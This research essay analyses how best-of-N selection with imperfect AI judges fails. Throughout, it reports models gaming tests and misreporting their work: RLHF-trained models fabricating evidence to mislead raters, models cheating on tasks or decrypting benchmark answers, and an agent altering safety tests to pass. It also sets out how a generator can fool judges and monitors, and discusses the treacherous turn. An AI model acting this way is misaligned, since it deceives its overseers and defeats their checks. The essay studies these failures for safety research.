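The filter gains the agent nothing by itself. Half the candidates that pass it still go against the agent's goal, the same share as before, and the agent can afford to submit them because the judge will throw them out. Someone who inspected a few submitted candidates at random would find nothing wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a normally distributed X: over all candidates, the agent's criterion is uncorrelated with its goal. (This holds only if X averages zero, a condition they leave out.)

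The agent's goal in this version is unrelated to quality, so the user loses no quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats the agent's goal and quality as naturally opposed, because they depend on the same resources. So suppose that quality is +1 or −1, that the agent wants it to be −1, and that X is +2 or −2.

| Quality | X | Judge score | Passes the agent's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | No |
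| −1 | +2 | 1 | Yes |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | No |

Without the filter, best-of-N almost always returns a good candidate once N is large, because the highest score belongs to a good one. With the filter, it returns a bad candidate whenever the sample contains one, which happens 99.9% of the time at N = 10. Half the submitted candidates are good in both cases, so the filter wouldn't hurt a user who picked at random, and all of the harm comes from selecting by the judge's score.

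All this assumes that the agent can predict the judge's error on each candidate. If it gets the sign of X right only 90% of the time, a few candidates will be both good and high-scoring. The chance of a good result then falls from 50% with one candidate to about 25% with four, but rises back to 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred. This recovery requires the agent's mistakes to be independent from one candidate to the next, which is doubtful when a single model writes all the candidates.

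Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, at least from adversaries that aren't superintelligent. In the example, a replacement judge whose X is independent of the old judge's would make best-of-N work again. A team could also test for adaptation by swapping its judge for an equally accurate one that the generator has had no exposure to. The new winners should be better on average if the generator had adapted to the old judge, and different but no better if the old failures were independent noise. The test can miss adaptation when the two judges share a weakness, and it can't distinguish a generator that adapted through training from one that adapted deliberately.

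Garrabrant's other suggestion is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, a plan that reaches Mars as fast as possible can't include much that serves someone else's purposes. It may well include an acceleration that kills the passengers, though, and Garrabrant says this approach isn't a good one, only the best he has.

### When the incentive creates the conflict

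The agent in the filtering model had its own goal before any judge came along. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the user creates the conflict by offering a reward. They call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. In symbols:

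agent's new goal = agent's old goal + judge score

Suppose somebody writes solutions for a living and prefers less work to more. The user starts paying one unit for each point of judge score. Gaining a point through better reasoning takes the writer three units of effort, while gaining one through neater headings takes a fifth of a unit. The writer adds headings and leaves the reasoning alone. The writer's old goal was not hostile to the user, and without the payment the writer would have had no reason to game the judge.

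This is the failure from adding a "Check" paragraph to every solution, except that the agent makes the change and the user may not know about it. In the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. Suppose the writer produces 50 private drafts for each solution and submits the one the judge would rate highest. A user who chooses among ten submissions believes that N is 10, but the winner is the best of 500. Even careful tests of the judge at N = 10 would therefore use too little selection pressure.

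Reinforcement learning on judge scores resembles such a payment. Gao and colleagues mention an early case in which a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball, though it had no plan to deceive.

### Accident, training and strategy

A convincing wrong answer can therefore arise in different ways, though people often call all of them deception. The generator may have made an error that happened to look right. Training may have made such answers more common because they earned high scores. Or the generator may have goals that differ from the user's and write the answer to get past a judge it knows will score it.

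Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment covers only the strategic case, because it requires an agent that has a different goal and selects knowing how the user will select. Accidental errors belong under regressional or extremal Goodhart. A generator trained to please judges is a borderline case. If it counts as an agent that has acquired the goal of scoring highly, it fits the cobra effect. Otherwise, the training process did the optimising, and the failure is causal or extremal.

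A more accurate judge helps when answers fool the judge by accident. If training has taught the generator to persuade the judge, the developer also has to change what training rewards. A strategic generator would study the new judge and adapt again.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be a useful category. It also objects that the adversarial type is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal types have statistical definitions, so nobody can show that the four types are exclusive or complete. Its author largely gave up the objection about definitions after concluding that Goodhart's law defies any single formalism, but still considered the category too broad. The post tries out some subdivisions. One is a reward that has its maximum in the right place but steers the agent the wrong way elsewhere. For example, an agent learning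 to cross a room collected penalties so often that it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode. Another is corrupted information, as when executives with bonuses for high earnings inflate the earnings they report.

Manheim conceded in a comment that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He later held that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right, and it is why adversarial Goodhart can't be identified from the curve of gold score against N. Identifying it requires evidence of what the generator knows about the judge and what it is trying to do.

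### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could.

Training produced convincing errors well before anyone had shown such strategies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to score well with a judge that imitates people's ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for contest problems and earned reward for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked code in a pilot study.

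The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, giving the readers three minutes and the students ten. People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but those answers were hardly more correct. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

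| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judge trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general-purpose judge | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by some factor. If people kept accepting correct answers at the same rate, these changes would cut that factor by at least a third. Lower effort doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

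On the reading questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the students' tests, which the model had never seen. The errors therefore fooled judges that were not used in training, which suggests that keeping a judge secret is a weak defence. People and the automated judges that imitate them probably share weaknesses, so a generator that exploits one will often exploit the other.

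When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers, which can be explained without a hidden aim. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector built to catch deliberate deception can evidently miss persuasion that training produced without any intention to deceive.

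The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models and judges under time pressure. It also used reinforcement learning and single answers, so it doesn't measure the effects of best-of-N selection. But it means the candidates in a best-of-N sample may carry the effects of heavy selection before the judge scores any of them.

### Models that reason about their judges

By 2026, leading models often recognised when they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

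The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. It also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during real work. A model that always suspected a test couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only when it was being judged.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema reasonably objects that the card barely estimates the size or direction of the effect. A transcript would count the same whether awareness made the model more careful or led it to cheat.

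The key question for the filtering model is whether the generator knows what the judge rewards. In the most useful experiment on this, from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Stating only that the model was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's true purpose raised performance substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered it.

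So models can act on beliefs about what a judge is looking for, as the filtering model requires. But all six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to look good to their evaluators. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Misguided attempts to satisfy the judge explain this pattern better than hidden goals do.

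In a smaller experiment with a different result, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt also mentioned that the task measured behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which would fit what Hsu and Arnesen found about stating a test's purpose.

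The same post gives an example of a persuasive account protecting a wrong answer. An automated grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After reading the model's description of them, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong and nearly overruled it. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the description differed from those in the code, and that the grader had been right.

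Models also act on what they infer about a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. The model was trying to answer correctly, but its method made the score meaningless as a measure of its ability to search the web. This is closer to the cobra effect than to a conflict that existed before the test.

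### Is there a different aim?

There is much less evidence that a model has a separate, lasting goal that shapes what it submits. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that misaligned behaviour then increased somewhat, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, but that no secretly malicious model appeared. Going along with a harmful request is a serious fault, but a model that does so isn't following a plan of its own.

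A model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A strategic agent that suspected a test would have had a strong reason to behave well. The invalid reasoning is still a problem for judges, because a judge that reads a model's justification may accept it.

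Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, though it lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in the evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment.

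That caution seems right, because a capable strategic agent would leave little evidence. Garrabrant's main AI example of adversarial Goodhart is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want for as long as it lacks the power to take over. A trustworthy system and a treacherous one would then both behave well in every test. Current models plainly meet the condition of knowing about judges, but it remains open whether any of them also has a different aim, and most of the observed failures have simpler explanations.

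### An opponent that searches for flaws

The main proposed defence is debate, in which another model is rewarded for exposing flaws in a candidate. In the counting problem, the opponent would point out that a solution arriving at 301 subtracts the multiples of 10 twice. The judge then only has to confirm the error instead of finding it.

The possible gain is large. Suppose the generator gets a problem right 5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An opponent then persuades the judge to reject 80% of the wrong answers it would have accepted, but also 10% of the correct ones. Acceptance now multiplies the odds of correctness by about 20 instead of 4.5, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 19% to 52%. But if the generator learns to make only the errors that this opponent tends to miss, and the opponent exposes just 10% of them,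 the factor drops back to 4.5. The opponent therefore helps only if it remains better at exposing real flaws than at inventing false ones as the generator adapts.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N on the arguments, keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without arguments. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

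Wen and colleagues used questions from the same collection and trained one of their judges on human ratings from the debate study, yet their models became more misleading. The obvious difference is that nobody argued the other side, but the comparison isn't clean because their readers had the passage in front of them and only three minutes to use it. They also pointed out that most researchers working on ways to help human evaluators, including debate, hadn't tested their methods on subtle, misleading errors.

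Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more modest results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate did better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

A dishonest debater can also hide the flaw in its case by breaking the case into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent, though sure something is wrong, can't find the error in a reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed debate rules to counter this and proved that an honest debater can win under them with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes a kind of stability, roughly that the conclusion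 doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of individual steps. A generator that knew the rules would have good reason to look for arguments without this stability.

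## Random candidates compared with candidates from a capable generator: what theory predicts

The harm a judge's errors can do depends on how often the generator writes answers that exploit them. A purely random source almost never writes such answers, but it almost never writes good ones either. A capable generator often writes good answers, and its mistakes tend to look like good answers.

### The most that selection can do

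Best-of-N can only return something the generator wrote. Take any kind of candidate, such as solutions that quote an invented answer key, and let q be the probability that a single attempt produces one. The system can't submit such a solution unless at least one of the N attempts produced it, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the N separate chances. Therefore

probability that the winner is of this kind ≤ N × q

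The limit doesn't depend on the judge, so it holds even for one that always ranks invented answer keys first. It also holds if the attempts aren't independent. If the generator invents an answer key once in a million attempts, best-of-100 will submit one in at most one run in 10,000. If it invents one once in 100 attempts, the limit is 100%, so it offers no protection. With independent attempts, the worst possible judge would then select an invented key in 63% of runs.

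The same limit applies to good answers. If one attempt in a million is right, best-of-100 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of returning a right answer, even with a perfect judge. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses all procedures that make no answer more than M times as likely as the generator does. Of these, the one that does best on the judge's scores returns a random answer from the top-scoring 1/M of the generator's answers. None of these procedures can match a policy that produces its good answers much more than M times as often as the generator does.

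*The Coverage Principle* (2025) derives a sufficient number of candidates by comparing the generator with a reference policy that does the task well. In the result, c is the share of the reference policy's answers that are at least M times as likely under that policy as under the generator. If c is at most one half and the judge is exact, best-of-N with N ≥ 2M × ln(1/ε) candidates comes within c + ε of the reference policy's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 candidates.

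With an imperfect judge, N can be too large as well as too small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs worst cases of both kinds. If N is too small, no method can gather enough information to compete with a good reference policy. If N is large, the sample includes answers that the generator seldom writes, and best-of-N overfits to the judge's errors on them. The useful range of N is therefore large enough for good answers to appear, but small enough to exclude bad answers that the judge scores higher.

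### The same judge with two different sources

Suppose a judge for the counting problem accepts only the right answer, 400, and the common wrong one, 301. The first source of candidates picks a number from 000 to 999 at random. The second is a language model that answers 400 in 90% of attempts and 301 in the other 10%.

| | Random numbers | Capable generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 0.1% | 90% |
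| Wrong candidates that the judge rejects | 99.9% | 0% |
| Accepted candidates that are correct | 50% | 90% |

The same judge looks excellent with the random source and useless with the capable one. Iyengar's measurements with the HumanEval tests showed a milder version of this effect. Yet the accepted answers are much better with the capable generator, because few of its candidates are wrong.

The judge raises the random source's accuracy from 0.1% to 50% but does not improve the language model's 90%. A capable generator produces better candidates, but selection can then improve the result less. Two calculations show how this happens with graded scores, using numbers chosen for illustration rather than estimated from real models.

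### Less variation to choose from

If a capable generator's candidates are similar in quality, noise has more effect on their ranking. When quality and noise are normally distributed, the shrinkage formula gives the winner's expected quality. In the table, the noise variance is fixed at 1, N = 100, and all values are relative to the generator's average.

| Standard deviation of quality | Winner's quality, perfect judge | Winner's quality, noisy judge | Winner's score, noisy judge |
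|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 2.58 |

Halving the spread of quality from 1 to 0.5 halves a perfect judge's gain but cuts the noisy judge's gain by more than two thirds. The best candidate is then closer to the average, and the noisy judge is also less likely to find it. Sampling more candidates is not a practical remedy, because the system would need about 500 trillion of them to get back to a gain of 1.77.

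The winner's score barely reflects this change. It falls only from 3.55 to 2.80, while its overstatement of quality grows from 1.77 to 2.24. A team that applies its judge's shrinkage factor from an older generator would therefore expect too much from the new one.

The better generator's gain from selection is smaller but still positive, and it is added to a higher average. If that average is more than 1.21 higher, the final answer is better than the weaker generator's. Whether better generators produce more uniform candidates probably varies by task. On a problem at the edge of its ability, a strong model's answers may vary more in quality than those of a weak model that always fails.

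### Wrong answers that score like right ones

Selection can become harmful when the generator is strong. A weak generator's mistakes are often obvious, but a strong generator's may have the same layout, vocabulary and confident tone as its correct answers. The judge's average scores for correct and incorrect answers then move closer together.

The turning point N*, where the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one, is very sensitive to the gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers. If the standard deviation is 0.25 larger for wrong answers' scores than for correct answers' scores, halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 lowers N* from about 2,980 to about 7.

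The same assumptions also put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. With a gap of 1, a candidate is at most 75% likely to be correct, whatever its score. With a gap of 0.5, the maximum is 61%. Best-of-N accuracy can't exceed these limits at any N, because it is the average of this probability over the winners' scores.

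A more accurate generator offsets part of this. If 90% of the candidates are correct and the gap is 0.5, the ceiling rises to about 93%, only three percentage points above the accuracy of submitting the first answer. With this gap, a score more than about 3 points above the wrong answers' mean is evidence against a candidate, however accurate the generator is. Once there are a few hundred candidates, most winners score that high, and selection does worse than submitting the first answer.

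The calculation assumes that the difference in spreads stays fixed as the means converge, but it may not. If a capable generator's mistakes resemble its correct answers closely enough, the spreads should converge too, and N* could increase again. In the extreme case, correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of scores, so selection neither helps nor hurts.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong considered a much larger search in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). The candidates are whole future worlds, and the judge is a person who inspects each one and approves or rejects it.

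In his thought experiment, a hostile superintelligent AI is allowed only to design worlds for people to inspect. It would design a "siren world", which seems irresistible to the inspector but hides terrible features. The AI would have plenty of room to hide them because a universe is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria.

Armstrong then removes the AI. If such worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through possible worlds will find them. It will also find what he calls marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but rank highest because everything in them serves to convince the inspector. Extra checks don't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too.

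His remedy depends on siren and marketing worlds being rare. They have to meet very specific conditions, so merely acceptable worlds should greatly outnumber them. In a comment, Armstrong gave the example of one acceptable world in 10^100 and one siren or marketing world in 10^120, and suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 random worlds. With 10^101, the chance of finding no acceptable world is about 1 in 22,000, and by the N × q limit the chance of meeting a siren or marketing world is at most 1 in 10^19.

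The same model works for ordinary best-of-N. Let g be the probability that an attempt is good and b the probability that it is deceptive, and assume that a deceptive candidate always beats a good one, which beats everything else. With independent attempts, the system returns a good candidate with probability

(1 − b)^N − (1 − b − g)^N

When both probabilities are small, the best N is about ln(1 + g/b)/g, and the highest achievable success rate depends only on the ratio g/b. At a fixed ratio, the rarity of good candidates affects only the number of attempts the system needs.

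| Good candidates | Deceptive candidates | Best N | Success at that N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 6.9 million | 99.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 2.4 million | 71.5% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 10 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 4 | 77.4% |

A capable generator isn't inherently more dangerous than a random source in this model, but it becomes dangerous at ordinary sample sizes. Drawing 100 candidates from the generator in the last row is routine and gives a success rate of 0.6%, while nobody is likely to draw 100 million from a random source by accident.

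### Objections to the siren argument

One commenter objected that Armstrong had shown only that the world that looks best probably isn't the best one, not that it is worse than a random world from the acceptable ones. If appearance and quality were unrelated within that group, choosing by appearance would do no harm. The objection is right, and it matches the result that errors independent of quality can't make the winner worse than a random pick.

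Armstrong replied that appearance and quality compete for resources, just as a world with the most bananas possible probably has no apples. Another commenter doubted that such trade-offs are the rule, because optimising a car for speed and efficiency also makes it aerodynamic, and education, wealth and equality tend to improve together. Armstrong answered that many worlds score well on two things, but the world with the highest score on one needn't score well on the other.

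Whether good qualities occur together or compete for resources depends on how hard the system selects. At moderate pressure, they may well occur together. Competition seems weak for a short mathematics solution, since clear writing takes little away from correct reasoning. It is stronger for a plan with a fixed budget, where money spent on impressing a reviewer can't pay for the work.

The objections about where the candidates come from matter more here. One commenter compared the search to a machine with a button that pays money but has a small chance of killing whoever presses it. Each press shows another world, and a few presses may be worth the risk. But if the AI can choose which worlds to show, nobody should press even once, because the first world could be a siren. The q in the limit is then close to 1, and no choice of N helps.

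Deceptive worlds can also be common without a hostile designer. Another commenter pointed out that a world run by an AI with slightly wrong values might look much like a good one. If such AIs are more common than ones with the right values, deceptive worlds would outnumber good ones. Armstrong's proposal for realistic searches also relies on deceptive worlds being rare. He imagined 25 yes-or-no decisions, which give about 33 million possible futures, and thought these unlikely to include a marketing world, on the crucial condition that none of the decisions would switch on an AI that optimises for the inspector's approval. A language model trained on people's ratings comes close to breaking that condition.

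### Why competence can be more dangerous than randomness

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue formally that random behaviour is safe and that competence makes an agent dangerous. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate score for them. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

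Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The second is the value the designer gets when an agent that fully understands the environment maximises a score unrelated to those preferences. In the cases that concern them, the second baseline is far lower than the first. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the two baselines.

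Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(t ‖ u)

Here t is the safety threshold, and u is the average value from maximising the best unrelated score, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and u, and it is large when t is well above u. Attainability, a, is the average chance that a capable agent aiming for a given outcome could bring it about, taken for the outcome where that average is highest.

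Attainability matters because the designer writes the score before anyone knows which outcomes the environment allows. A score that identifies a single safe outcome is of little use if the agent can't reach that outcome. If only one outcome in a thousand turns out to be possible, the score must rank a safe outcome first in each of about a thousand situations.

Suppose, for illustration, that t = 0.5 and u = 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion comparisons. The largest training set in Aouad and colleagues' experiment had 300,000. If a is one in ten, 40 bits could satisfy the bound.

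Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A very capable one could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes would raise the score, but together they risk a catastrophic blackout.

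The theorem's weakest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. But real judges are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. In this version, *a* is the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be just as small, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems plausible for narrow groups. For a broad group such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", a capable agent could nearly always succeed, so the bound would be very weak.

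### Limited capability

The same paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it names Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, and may move away from it only at a price:

λ × (expected score) − (KL divergence from the starting mixture)

A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the score contains, there is some score and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, provided only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a way to find λ, and it doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

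Best-of-N resembles this kind of constraint because it keeps the result close to the starting distribution. With N policies drawn from the uninformed mixture, the N × q limit would keep rare disasters rare at moderate N. A capable language model is a very different starting point because its training has given it a great deal of information about the world, so its plans can include effective ways to disable a safety test. If developers also trained it on an imperfect score, most of the optimisation took place before anyone drew a sample, and keeping N small limits only the further optimisation from selection.

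The catastrophe theorem itself applies less well to a judge selecting among candidate answers. It concerns an agent that finds the best of all possible policies, not the best of 100 attempts, and it assumes a score that depends only on outcomes. It doesn't cover a judge that reads a mathematics solution, because that judge rates the text. It comes closer to applying when the judge scores an agent's plans by their predicted results.

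### A bad proxy always exists, but how likely is it?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* whether an agent's values can pass a strict test and still lead to the worst possible result. In their simplest example, an agent controls two railway switches, with four possible states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 would choose the crash. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong valuation can always lead an agent to choose the worst one.

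For a continuous world, the theorem requires that the agent's values differ from people's by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. A catastrophic proxy that meets this requirement exists however small α and β are. Such a proxy can copy people's values almost everywhere and add a very thin spike at the worst state. Random tests almost never land on the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up there.

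Cross and colleagues say that such a proxy is unnatural, and that their theorem doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Marklund and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that nearly any outcome-based score with too little information leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, but they need stronger assumptions. The existence result from Cross and colleagues is, on its own, a weak reason to expect disaster from a particular judge.

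Another of Cross and colleagues' models shows a more natural failure, in which the agent cares about everything people care about but gives those things different weights. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The agent can end up at any outcome where improving one thing means giving up some of another, including whichever of these outcomes people like least, but this is a total catastrophe only if the set of possible outcomes is oddly shaped.

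The spike is much less dangerous to best-of-N than to an unlimited optimiser. If the test cases come from the generator itself, β replaces q in the N × q limit, so the chance that any of the N candidates has a judge score more than α away from its true quality is less than N × β. If none does, the winner's quality is within 2α of the best candidate's. With β = 1 in 100,000 and N = 100, this guarantee fails in fewer than one run in 1,000.

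To be 95% confident that β is below 1 in 100,000, a team must check about 300,000 random candidates against a gold score and find no large errors. The result applies only to the generator and the kind of questions that the team tested. Further training against the judge can make the spike a common answer, and a generator with information about where the spike is can write that answer on its first attempt.

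## What measurements show as generators improve

If a capable generator's mistakes look more like its correct answers, judges should miss more of them. Measurements confirm this for ordinary answers, before any selection. It is less clear whether a stronger generator also makes selection or training more damaging, because the experiments measure different things and many of them use small models.

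### How many mistakes judges catch

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 15 models as both generators and judges. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Without seeing the answer key, the judges then assessed eight answers per question from each generator, half of them wrong where possible.

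The judges caught a smaller share of a generator's mistakes when the generator was stronger. When Qwen2.5 72B judged mathematics, its true negative rate was 0.68 on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 on answers by Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects. Their true positive rates were already high and rose a little with stronger generators. The comparison of true negative rates used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so differences in the problems don't explain the fall.

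The judges assessed ordinary answers instead of the winners of a large sample, so this isn't overoptimisation either. A strong generator makes the judge's task harder even at N = 1.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. In the counting problem, a weak generator might work out 301 and then give 310 as its answer. A strong one would be more likely to leave out the multiples of 10 and reason consistently from there to 301. When the researchers had another language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

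This explanation fits the data but may be incomplete. The figure of 0.17 comes from one Qwen model judging another, and two models from the same family may share mistakes as well as a style. A shared family can't explain the whole trend, since judges from other families showed it too. The models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the direction of the trend is a better guide than the exact rates.

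Judges rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges in training, reports that judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct one.

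### What such a judge adds

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the weak generator's correct answers and all of the strong generator's, with true negative rates of 0.68 for the weak generator and 0.17 for the strong one. By the precision formula, when the judge accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 2.8 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the strong one. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct, for several assumed generator accuracies.

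| Generator's accuracy | Judge catches 68% of wrong answers | Judge catches 17% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 23% |
| 50% | 74% | 55% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% |

This judge raises the accuracy of a strong generator that is right 80% of the time to about 83%, a gain of less than three percentage points. Drawing more candidates and submitting a random accepted one can't improve on that. A weak generator whose mistakes the judge catches 68% of the time would need to be right only 63% of the time to reach the same 83%.

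Zhou and colleagues saw real generators catch up in this way. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. Among the answers accepted by the judge, GPT-4o, the difference was 2.5 points. Over a whole subject, the judge usually closed a smaller share of the gap between two generators, 30 to 50%.

A better judge helped least when the generator was strong. As a judge, GPT-4o improved strong generators' results by at most about 10 points, and the far smaller Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well. On hard textual reasoning problems, the average of the judges' true positive and true negative rates was below 50%. This means they accepted a smaller share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, so an answer they accepted was less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

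### Do larger generators overoptimise more?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model as the judge. The larger generator gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both generators peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger one might overoptimise substantially faster. The gap between judge score and gold score was also almost the same for both. They found similar results with judges of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. They tested only these two generator sizes and warned that a closer study might find trends they had missed.

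The fall in true negative rates is consistent with this finding. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, while the gap between judge score and gold score also depends on how many wrong answers there are, and a stronger generator writes fewer.

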